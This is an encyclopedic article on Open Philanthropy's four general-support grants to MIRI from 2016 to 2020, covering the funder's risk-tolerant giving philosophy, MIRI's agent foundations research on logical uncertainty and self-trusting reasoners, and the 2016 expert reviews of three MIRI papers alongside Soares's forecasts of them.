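# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other theory groups, from 2016

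## Open Philanthropy, MIRI and the grants in outline

Between 2016 and 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco, recommended four grants totaling $14,606,250 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does mathematical research meant to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. All four grants were for general support, so MIRI could spend the money on any of its work. Open Philanthropy recommended the first after a review in which its experts mostly found MIRI's mathematics unimpressive, and the later grants were far larger. The published record lists no general support for MIRI after 2020, though other groups doing mainly theoretical work on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue goals good for people) kept receiving money.

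### The funder

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), between the first MIRI grant and the second. On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the old name had come to suggest a single family's foundation, though by then the staff were also raising and directing money from other donors.

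Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and other bodies paid them. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, the payer was usually Tuna and Moskovitz's Good Ventures Foundation. For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked, as it later put it, "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Its staff investigated possible grants, debated them and decided the amounts. Coefficient Giving counts more than $8 billion in grants since 2014, and MIRI's general support amounts to less than 0.2 percent of that.

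Open Philanthropy was unusually willing to fund work that would probably fail. In *Hits-based giving*, published in April 2016, four months before the first MIRI grant, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky (2016), wrote that it would support work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. Expected value here is the sum of the good each possible outcome would do, multiplied by that outcome's probability. Karnofsky's example compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000, so its expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, and Open Philanthropy would count the two as equally good.

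Karnofsky's models were the Rockefeller Foundation's support for farming research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for the research behind the contraceptive pill. He admitted that nobody knows how many projects failed for each such success. Two of the rules he drew from the general idea matter for research that few people can judge. The funder would not insist on strong evidence before giving, and it would learn what experts thought without deferring to them. But Karnofsky thought it a bad sign if no expert at all shared the funder's view of a subject.

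This reasoning depends heavily on how large the benefit would be if the research succeeded. If the 5,000 in the example were 2,500, the risky grant would clearly be the worse one, and nobody can measure the benefit of research on AI systems that do not yet exist. The approach therefore allows a funder to back work that most experts doubt, but gives little help in choosing which doubtful work to back. It also means that a grant alone does not show that Open Philanthropy expected the research to succeed.

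### MIRI

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and Open Philanthropy regarded MIRI as part of it. For years the institute mostly wrote about the dangers of advanced AI, tried to interest influential thinkers in them, and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University took over the conference in December 2012. The institute agreed to give up its similar name and became MIRI in January 2013. A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research, and Open Philanthropy also dates MIRI's full-time technical work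 from that year. By 2016 MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and worked outside mainstream academia.

In May 2016 MIRI added a second line of research. Half the team would spend most of at least the next year studying what would follow if methods like those of present-day machine learning produced AI with general intelligence. MIRI (2016) listed eight problems. One was to build a classifier that detects when its training data don't settle how to classify a case. If every training photograph with a tank is cloudy and every one without a tank is sunny, the system can't tell whether to sort photographs by tank or by weather, so it should ask a human about a tank in sunshine. Another problem was to make new instances of a concept without producing extreme ones. For example, a machine that has studied 100 burritos should not make tiny ones because they are cheap and still technically burritos.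 Open Philanthropy's 2016 review covered MIRI's older programme, agent foundations, because the new agenda had started too recently.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner that is itself part of the world should form beliefs and make decisions. Soares and Fallenstein gave the standard statement of the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), using chess to explain its purpose. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, which was to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the ends. No computer can build the full tree, but someone who understands it can see what a practical chess program is approximating and why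 its short cuts might work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence before anyone built a machine more capable than people. They conceded that practice has come before theory in many fields, but argued that this is the wrong order where mistakes can cost lives.

The programme has three parts. One is about systems that accept correction and shutdown, and another is about how a system could learn what people value. The largest, highly reliable agent design, contains four problems and is aimed at complete and principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making. All the work that Open Philanthropy's experts reviewed in 2016 belongs to this part.

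One problem is how an agent inside the world should learn about that world. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff had given an elegant answer for an agent outside it. The agent receives one bit at a time from an environment, which may be any computer program, and has to predict the bits to come. It gives simpler programs more weight and discards those that the data contradict. This assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through a single channel, which isn't true of real machines. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary search algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks of the circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced that design.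 For an agent inside its environment, nobody had worked out which possible worlds it should consider, how to weigh them, or how to score its performance. Goals make the problem harder. An agent told to produce diamond, defined by its atomic structure, has to find the atoms in its own model of the world, which may be a program built on quantum physics with no obvious atoms in it.

Another problem, from decision theory, is what it means to say that an agent could have acted otherwise when the agent is a deterministic program. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each either cooperate or defect. Suppose that both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Now suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning, the program treats its opponent's move as fixed and defects, because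 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both copies therefore get 1. But the copies must make the same move, so the only possible outcomes were 3 points each or 1 point each. The difficulty is defining this logical link so that the agent can take it into account. Soares and Fallenstein ask what should happen if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or behaves the same way only 98 percent of the time.

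Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that logic already settles but that would take too much computation to work out. For example, a box might have one chute going in, two coming out, and a complicated Rube Goldberg machine between them. Someone with the full plans of the machine may still have no idea which chute a ball will come out of. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this state of mind, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it believes. If statement A implies statement B, for instance, B must be at least as probable as A. To always obey that rule, a reasoner would have to know every implication, however long the proof, and no real reasoner does. It is an open question which rules a limited reasoner can follow instead, and what probabilities it should start from. The other problems partly depend on the answer, since an agent predicting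 the results of its own plans nearly always faces the same difficulty of having information whose consequences it can't fully work out.

The last problem arises when an agent has to judge another that is more capable than itself, such as a successor it is about to build. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone, which engineers might verify will obey certain rules of engagement, with an artificial general, which has to run a whole war and will come up with strategies its makers did not foresee. An agent that could predict everything its successor would do would already be as clever as the successor, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks the natural argument for doing so, which is that the agent's own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way. A consistent formal system of any real strength cannot prove its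 own consistency, so an agent that relies on proofs in such a system cannot certify even an equal that uses the same one. Soares and Fallenstein call reasoning about more capable agents Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict minds cleverer than one's own.

### The grants

The four general-support grants were these:

| Award date | Amount | Term | Who decided |
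|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Open Philanthropy staff, chiefly Nick Beckstead, Daniel Dewey and Holden Karnofsky |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2019, raised in November 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Committee for Effective Altruism Support |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Committee for Effective Altruism Support |
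| **Total** | **$14,606,250** | | |

The committee in the last two rows consisted of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers, whose combined judgments set the size of each grant. The 2019 figure includes $540,000 added that November to the $2,112,500 that MIRI (2019) first announced. The 2019 grant supplemented the three-year grant of 2017, so their terms overlap and the rows are not successive budgets. The 2020 grant makes up more than half of the total. Its two-year term comes from MIRI (2020), because Open Philanthropy stated only the amount.

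Good Ventures paid $6,243,750 of that last grant, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. MIRI at first attributed the other $1.46 million to a new partnership between Open Philanthropy and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy then decided against the partnership, and other funders, whom MIRI did not name, provided the money.

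The table omits some smaller sums. Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for a retraining project at MIRI, which would pay programmers and other technical people to spend three to six months moving into work on AI risk. This was a "discretionary" grant, which a programme officer could make through a much shorter approval process. Adding it to the general support gives $14,756,250, consistent with the EA Forum entry's figure of over $14.7 million as of July 2022. MIRI also received money on behalf of AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about advanced AI, rather than for its own research. This included a two-year grant of $100,000 in June 2018 and $50,000 that Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* dates to November 2020. An earlier $32,000 for AI Impacts, in December 2016, may not have passed through MIRI.

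### The evidence

The case is well documented for its size, though unevenly. The public sources include Open Philanthropy's anonymised reviews of three MIRI papers, MIRI's forecasts of the reviewers' opinions, a programme officer's numerical estimate of the research's prospects, MIRI's announcements, and a grant page for each award. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff drafted the pages after a grant was approved, and the grant's investigator then checked the text. MIRI's staff also read at least three of the four pages before publication. The pages are therefore official explanations, and may leave out what people said in internal discussions. Detailed write-ups stopped being the default in September 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why we don’t write in detail about every grant*, so the 2016 page is a long essay and the 2020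 page is two short paragraphs. Open Philanthropy has not published the internal write-ups behind the decisions, the committee members' individual judgments, the reviews of MIRI's unpublished results, or any review by one of the four technical advisers, who did not give permission. In 2016 it also planned to add its detailed assessment of agent foundations to the grant page, which still has only the conclusions. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* states that the "vast majority" of grants appear in its public databases, with rare exceptions, so the lack of an entry for MIRI after 2020 is good evidence, but not proof, that general support stopped.

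## What the expert reviewers of 2016 said about MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy judged agent foundations in 2016 mainly by having experts read individual papers closely. MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, favouring newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether one more researcher at MIRI would add anything of value, and to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who was by then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

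One of the five, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about reflection, which here means a system's reasoning about computations like its own. The other four were about logical uncertainty. They were two finished papers from work led by Scott Garrabrant, an incomplete draft by Vadim Kosoy on "optimal predictors", and a result on "logical induction" that MIRI had not written up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep confidential. Nate Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, gave a slightly different list in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He counted Garrabrant's two papers as one result and included a paper on a problem in game theory as the fifth. Open Philanthropy chose to leave that paper out. MIRI later explained on the EA Forum that, of the papers it had sent, only that one was written with academic readers in mind.

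Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers, and two of them reviewed each of the four written works. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers, though its paper-by-paper counts come to only seven reviews. Each paper on logical uncertainty had two, and the paper on reflection, for which it struggled to find anyone with the right background, had one. MIRI presented the unwritten result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, and both reviewed it in writing. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, with many conversations at MIRI. At the end, he, Nick Beckstead, Holden Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the work.

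The external reviewers and the technical advisers were asked different questions. In an email that Soares reproduces, Beckstead explained that external reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were and how hard they were to get. They would also judge significance, but only for understanding how to reason when one can't work out every consequence of what one knows. Beckstead told MIRI that this did not mean significance for reducing AI risk, so a harsh external review is evidence about the mathematics but little evidence about safety. The technical advisers were asked about significance for reducing AI risk, and about how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda. Comments on novelty and technical quality were optional on their form, so a harsh review from an adviser may be about safety alone.

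Open Philanthropy published nine of the reviews in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). They cover the three finished papers. External reviewers wrote five of them, and advisers wrote the other four.

### Reflection in a theorem prover

Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file, but can replace itself with a new version. An obvious safeguard is to let it install a new version only if it is given a proof that the new version is safe. To verify the original system, one then has to know that any statement it accepts a proof of is true. Logicians call a rule of the form "if this statement is provable, then it is true" a reflection principle. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is again an obstacle, because for the statement 0 = 1 the principle amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which means that the system is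 consistent.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, partly got around this by making a stronger assumption. They worked with HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Kumar and others had already put a copy of HOL inside HOL and proved that anything provable in the inner copy is true in every mathematical structure that fits its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that builds one particular structure in which a statement means the same as it does outside. Any statement provable in the inner copy is true in that structure, and so is also true outside. To guarantee that the structure exists, they assumed a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size too large to reach by combining smaller sets or by taking all the subsets of a smaller set.

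The outer system therefore always assumes more than the inner one, which seems to rule out a program that may replace itself repeatedly. Fallenstein and Kumar dealt with this by counting the cardinals. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates, and let C(t) mean, roughly, that there are t of these large cardinals, each bigger than the last. The original system installs version v only with a proof that, for every t, C(t) implies Safe(t, v). Applying the reflection principle to that proof requires one more cardinal, so this establishes only that C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). But if the original is safe until its first update, and every version it might install is safe for t updates after that, then the original is safe for t + 1. So C(t + 1) implies safety for t + 1 updates of the original system, and each new version can use the same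 argument about its own successors.

MIRI did this in software because, according to its *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein worried that people who studied only the mathematics would have a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lay. The project revealed difficulties that the theory had not, mostly to do with how HOL handles statements that apply to many types of object at once. Fallenstein and Kumar did not build a self-replacing system, leaving that for later.

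Open Philanthropy's external reviewer liked this paper. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had previously built a general-purpose proof checker that could do this kind of reasoning to any chosen depth. The reviewer estimated that roughly 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately, because it takes both a deep knowledge of logic and skill in writing proof software. One of them could probably finish the programming in well under a year, though planning the project had required conceptual leaps. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their principle on an actual self-updating program, and did not seem to have written a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which such a program would need. The reviewer found it hard to predict how far the method would go in practice, but called the results an important milestone and thought follow-up work deserved support.

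Neither adviser felt qualified to judge the paper's technical merit, though one thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. Both doubted whether the problem matters. One argued that a system reasoning with probabilities could come to trust itself from evidence of its own reliability, much as people do, and would not need a proof. This adviser also thought the history of AI suggested that nobody would understand practical systems in such a principled way. The adviser still called the work "fairly typical" of safety research in its promise, and thought that anyone who believed the question had an obvious answer had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument.

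The other adviser was less favorable, and thought advanced AI would probably rely on heuristics (rules of thumb that usually work) and use logic only where it helped. If AI did work by proving theorems, the adviser thought, it would probably take much longer to arrive, and there would be easier ways around the obstacle. For example, each system could trust its successors for a fixed number of generations, or it could improve only some of its parts. This adviser was "really unexcited about this as safety research" and rated it less promising than usual.

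Soares agreed with much of this. He wrote that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He also expected well-founded probabilistic reasoning to avoid the problem, since people more or less manage to trust themselves. MIRI wanted to find out exactly how such self-trust can work, and used logic because it was the best tool available for stating claims about programs. It had tried improving a system part by part and found that this did not help. Fixing the number of generations would suppress the problem without explaining it. Soares replied to the point about heuristics that a heuristic approximates some other method, and probably won't work well if that method wouldn't work.

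That last reply is weaker than it looks. Soares had just conceded that people rely on heuristics and trust themselves tolerably well without a theory of why, and AI systems might do the same. He attributed the underlying disagreement to two other questions: how hard it is to make a very capable system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change what kind of AI people build first. A review of a paper about HOL could not settle either question. The follow-up project had been "slow going" because HOL itself needed more development.

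### Inductive coherence

In MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), Soares called Garrabrant's two papers perhaps the institute's most significant results of the past year. He explained that they deal with two things a good reasoner should do about claims it has not had time to check. The first is to notice logical relations. "This program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, even before anyone runs the program. The second is to notice frequencies. The digits of pi seem to be evenly spread, so the probability that a very distant digit is a 7 should be about 10 percent until somebody computes it. MIRI had a method for each task but could not get one method to do both.

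*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) dealt with the logical relations between mathematical statements. Probabilities for such statements are called coherent if every theorem gets probability 1 and if, whenever two statements can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their probabilities. No computer program can achieve this, since it would have to recognise every theorem. Requiring only that a program's estimates approach coherent values as it runs forever is too weak, because a program could give a theorem any probability until it found the proof, then jump to 1, and still meet the requirement. Such a program might give no useful estimate of a computation's result until it had run the computation.

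Their stronger condition works on lists of statements. Write Mₙ(φ) for the program's estimate of the probability of φ at stage n, where later stages get more computing time. Take three lists of statements that some simple procedure can write out quickly, and suppose that at every position n one can prove that exactly one of the three statements φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true. Then the estimates must satisfy

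Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) → 1 as n grows.

The estimate for a contradiction, ⊥, must also go to 0, and if each statement in a list implies the next, the estimates along that list must converge.

To apply this to theorems, let φₙ be any quickly written list of theorems and put ⊥ in both of the other lists. Exactly one of the three statements is true each time, so Mₙ(φₙ) + 2Mₙ(⊥) → 1. Since Mₙ(⊥) → 0, it follows that Mₙ(φₙ) → 1. Far enough down the list, the program gives the nth theorem a probability near 1 by the nth stage, even if the shortest proof is much too long for it to have found.

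Garrabrant and colleagues also described a program that meets the condition. It generates random programs, treats each one's output as a list of mathematical claims, and keeps the claims unless it finds that they contradict the axioms or claims it has already kept. A statement's probability is the chance that the program ends up keeping it. At stage n, the program searches proofs of length up to 2ⁿ for contradictions. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ strings of length 2ⁿ, a number with more than 300 digits by stage 10.

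The first of Open Philanthropy's external reviewers, who was doing research on a related topic, objected to this running time, which mathematicians call double-exponential, among other things. The reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but "fairly straightforward", and saw no reason why these were the right conditions to impose. A decision-maker who has to act early may have an estimate that is close to its final value or nowhere near it, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no program could work out which. The reviewer also saw no obvious way to include what the decision-maker already believed. After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, the reviewer thought their writers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer asked readers to take this remark with a huge grain of salt, and was enthusiastic about the general area.

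The second external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" either, and wanted natural examples where the new method gives sensible probabilities and older ones don't. This reviewer also thought the paper was aiming for the 10 percent answer for a distant digit of pi, although Garrabrant and colleagues write that they have no reason to expect their method to give such answers. The misreading hardly affects the reviewer's main complaint, that nothing in the paper helps anyone assign probabilities with limited computing time.

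Only one adviser's review of this paper is public. The adviser found it much better written than the average conference submission, and thought that a flaw in an AI system's reasoning could be extremely dangerous, though not a very likely source of trouble. But the adviser objected that inductive coherence measures how powerful a reasoner eventually becomes, not how safe it is. A system that misses some patterns could be perfectly safe if it were as uncertain as it should be, while an inductively coherent system could be certain of something false today as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The adviser preferred research such as the work on Q-learning, a standard way of training AI systems by reward. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overrates how good a situation is, and had developed a corrected version that also performed better. The adviser rated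 the paper between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", but thought it very possible that they had misjudged the result.

Soares did not claim much for the paper by itself. He agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave one from ordinary arithmetic, which has infinitely many axioms. Some earlier methods treat these axioms as independent, which gives the whole set a probability of zero. (If each axiom had probability 0.9, a hundred of them together would have about 0.00003.) A reasoner that gives the axioms zero probability can't reason from them. On running time, he said that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. Existing theories of ideal reasoning describe things that no computer could do at all, so he saw a doubly exponential algorithm as progress, mainly because it was computable. He thought the Q-learning research was good too, but expected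 other people to do it without MIRI.

His answer on running time is reasonable for theoretical work. The complaint about limits is harder to answer, because all the conditions concern what happens as n grows without bound. A program could therefore give absurd answers for its first billion stages and still be inductively coherent.

### Online learning with unbounded delays

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) addresses the frequencies. It uses online learning, a standard machine learning set-up in which a forecaster predicts one outcome after another and tries to do about as well as the best of a group of rival forecasters. The forecaster's regret is the difference between its total loss and that of the best rival. In this paper the outcomes are the results of ever larger computations, so the delay before they arrive grows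 without limit.

An example with coins shows why regret then becomes a bad measure. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and they learn how each coin landed only after making all their predictions about it. The coins are fair, so a sensible forecaster always predicts 50 percent and loses 1/4 each time under a squared-error score. A gambler who always predicts heads loses nothing on heads and 1 on tails. Suppose the first two coins land tails and the third lands heads. After 111 predictions, the sensible forecaster has lost 27.75 and the gambler only 11. If the third coin had landed tails, the gambler would have lost 111, but one who always predicts tails would have lost nothing. After all the predictions about a coin, whichever gambler predicted it correctly is well ahead of the sensible forecaster.

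EvOp, the algorithm Garrabrant and colleagues proposed, compares forecasters two at a time and counts a prediction only if the result of the last one it counted was already known. Each coin then counts at most once, and over many coins the gamblers fall behind. They proved that if some forecaster in the group makes the best possible predictions on part of the series, EvOp's predictions on that part come to match them. They could say little about how long this takes, and wrote that calling their bounds weak "is an understatement".

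The first of Open Philanthropy's external reviewers for this paper found gaps in the proof of a lemma on which the main theorem depends. To show that the best forecaster does not fall behind, Garrabrant and colleagues needed the luck in each prediction to have an expected value of zero, given what was known when the prediction was made. The reviewer argued that they had defined "what was known" to include information about the length of the thinned-out list, which depends on later events. The reviewer also objected that they had treated a random quantity as a fixed number and had assumed without proof that their sequence was a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the step before. The reviewer could not establish that the result was valid, but suspected that considerable effort would repair it.

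Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's three authors, published a note of clarifications, and MIRI added them to the paper. The revised proof bounds the probability for each fixed value of the random quantity and adds up the bounds, as the reviewer had suggested.

The same reviewer thought the team had got some of the earlier research wrong. *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, by Quanrud and Khashabi, had shown that standard algorithms keep regret within a constant multiple of √D, where D is the sum of all the delays. The result does not require the delays to stay below any fixed limit, and the reviewer said that MIRI's researchers had missed it. The criticism was fair, but the result doesn't solve the coin problem. The delays there are about as long as the whole series so far, so after T predictions D is at least of the order of T², and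 √D is at least of the order of T. The bound on total regret therefore grows at least as fast as the number of predictions, and doesn't guarantee that the average regret will shrink.

The reviewer also asked why the team had not used the best-known algorithm, which weights each forecaster according to its record. Soares answered that the coins were designed to defeat it. After a long run of heads, the algorithm gives nearly all the weight to the forecaster that bets on heads, so it predicts heads for the next coin with near certainty. Making later results count for less would work for this series, but not for one whose runs lengthened much faster.

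A second external reviewer doubted the coin argument altogether, because on average the sensible forecaster should have no lasting regret. Whether this is right depends on the order of two steps. If one averages over the coins first and then picks the best gambler, the sensible forecaster does better, with a loss of 1/4 per prediction against 1/2 for either gambler. If one picks the best gambler for each outcome of the coins and then averages, the sensible forecaster does worse, because one of the gamblers has always called the last and longest run correctly. Garrabrant and colleagues' definition uses the second order. Soares did not argue the point. He called the review "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it.

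The two external reviewers differed widely on how hard the work was. The first thought that an expert, such as a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor, could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write them up correctly. The second thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could do it in "a day or two". But the second reviewer described the main result as an algorithm that finishes in finite time, while the theorem also establishes that the predictions become as good as the best forecaster's. The lower estimate is therefore partly for an easier problem. MIRI said the proof took less than a week, which falls between the two estimates. It also admitted that the results in both of Garrabrant's papers were "pretty easy" once someone was looking for them, and said that the impressive part was how he had arrived at the questions.

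The external reviewers agreed more about significance. The first called the results "vaguely relevant" to reasoning with limited computing power, and thought it close to self-defeating to study that subject with an algorithm that has unlimited computing power. The second found the set-up too general and too unrealistic to be fruitful. Other researchers have since worked on delays with no upper limit. For instance, *Multi-agent online optimization with delays* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2022) extended a range of existing results to such delays in a different setting.

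The adviser whose review is public thought that the paper assumed away the hard part. The adviser reasoned that if some forecaster already makes the best possible predictions, then one that does well on short computations will also do well on long ones, so it is unsurprising that an algorithm can learn to follow it. The adviser's rating was either "less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance". But the adviser found logical uncertainty very interesting and thought that someone should explore MIRI's general approach, since systems that people understand in theory are likely to be safer. Soares replied that MIRI had wanted an algorithm that, given every possible computation, learns to predict the predictable ones, and that only strong assumptions made this possible. He wrote that it "still isn't a very large result" but was less trivial than the first external reviewer had recognised.

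Soares thought the interesting finding was that the simplest methods for the two tasks, respecting logical relations and learning frequencies, did not combine. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had also called this perhaps more interesting than the paper itself. According to Soares, attempts to combine the two led to *Logical Induction* (2016), the result that Christiano and Dewey had seen only as a presentation. Open Philanthropy reviewed the two papers one at a time, so its external reviewers were never asked about the connection that MIRI valued most.

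### The overall findings

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations. Reviewers of both kinds had found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The paper on reflection was a notable exception, and Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews. MIRI had predicted that most reviewers would not be impressed.

With the advisers' help, Open Philanthropy also tried to judge how much work the reviewed results represented, comparing them to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought that a student with a supervisor would get substantially more done in that time. This is a severe comparison, since the four written works had seven authors between them, though not all were full-time MIRI staff. A commenter on MIRI's fundraising post, who was otherwise worried by the review,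 thought the comparison unfair because of how the papers had been selected. The objection has some merit, because the selection favoured newer staff and left out a paper that MIRI thought academics would like better, so the comparison doesn't measure everything MIRI did in those 18 months. But MIRI had put these results forward as noteworthy. The comparison also only summarised the advisers' impressions in conversation, and nobody calculated it from hours worked or papers published.

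The advisers and Open Philanthropy's own staff judged the papers' relevance separately from their quality. The adviser who thought the reflection paper looked like MIRI's most impressive work also rated it less promising than usual for safety. Open Philanthropy reported that the advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems of agent foundations would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some thought solutions could be useful but would be hard to reach, and some thought versions of the research could have significant value if someone pursued them effectively. Christiano, who had thought about such questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", but did not attach that caution to its finding of limited progress.

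The advisers agreed most firmly, in a "strong consensus", that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Deep learning trains large networks of simple units on data, and nobody writes down the rules a network uses to reach its answers. The published reviews suggest reasons for the advisers' view. One adviser expected developers to train systems to reason well and then test whether they were reliable, without any theory of how they reasoned. Another thought the work on reflection would matter only if AI developed very differently from how it seemed to be developing. Open Philanthropy reported no such consensus about AI that arrived later or by other methods.

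## MIRI's forecasts of the reviews, and the dispute over what they could show

Before Open Philanthropy sent the papers out, Beckstead asked Soares and Yudkowsky to predict the reviews. He thought the predictions might help Open Philanthropy interpret the results, and he invited the two to propose a better test if they considered the exercise a waste of time. Soares replied with his probabilities that reviewers would find each paper "good", "bad" or "meh" (so-so). He warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers, though he had some basis for them because he expected the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* to resemble those MIRI had already received from IJCAI, a large AI conference.

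### The forecasts and the results

Soares made these forecasts for the external reviewers:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviews, neither impressed |
| Online learning with unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two critical reviews, one finding gaps in the main proof |
| Optimal predictors (Kosoy's draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Two unpublished reviews |
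| Reflection in a theorem prover | 25% | 65% | 10% | One favorable review |

He gave no forecast for logical induction, which no external reviewer saw.

Nobody asked the reviewers to choose among Soares's three words, so sorting the five published reviews into them is a matter of judgment. The review of the reflection paper clearly counts as "good". The second review of *Inductive Coherence* was lukewarm, which fits "meh". The second reviewer of the paper on delays thought it added very little to what was known, which sounds like "bad". The other two are harder to place. The first reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* found the writing clear but saw little use in the model, and the first reviewer of the paper on delays could not confirm the main proof but thought the result was new.

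If those two reviews count as "meh", the totals are one bad, three meh and one good. Soares's probabilities give almost the same expected totals, with 1.35 bad, 2.99 meh and 0.66 good (the last is 2 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.08 + 0.10). If both count as "bad", the totals are three bad, one meh and one good, a noticeably worse reception than he expected.

The totals don't show which paper got which review. A squared-error score accounts for this by counting the category that occurred as 1 and the other two as 0, then adding up the squared differences between those values and the forecast. For the reflection paper it is 0.25² + 0.65² + (1 − 0.10)² = 1.295. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who knew nothing and gave each category a probability of one third would always score 0.67. Soares's average over the five reviews is 0.57 if the two doubtful ones were "meh" and 0.82 if they were "bad", so he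 did a little better or a little worse than that baseline depending on how one reads those two reviews. Five reviews are too few to show whether he was a good forecaster.

Soares was most clearly wrong about the reflection paper. He expected most reviewers not to understand it, and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorems. The one external reviewer understood it well and called it "exceptionally well-written". Soares seems to have been imagining a typical computer scientist, while Open Philanthropy had found someone who knew the details of earlier attempts to build such systems.

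Soares also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result on delays incorrect, apart from typos, or if the reviewers found serious technical flaws in any of the papers. The first reviewer of the paper on delays found gaps, and the second was not convinced that all its arguments were rigorous. MIRI later defended the theorem in its clarifications, but Soares had been too confident about how a specialist would judge the written proof.

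Soares's descriptions of what reviewers would write were more accurate than his numerical forecasts. He predicted that most reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* would accept the mathematics, doubt that it had been hard, and not quite see what problem it was meant to solve. The first reviewer wrote something close to this. For the paper on delays, he predicted complaints that MIRI had ignored the usual simplifications in online learning. The first external reviewer thought the existing framework would have been enough, and an adviser wondered why the proof was more complicated than the standard approach. Soares wrote afterwards that the adviser's comment was exactly the response he had been imagining.

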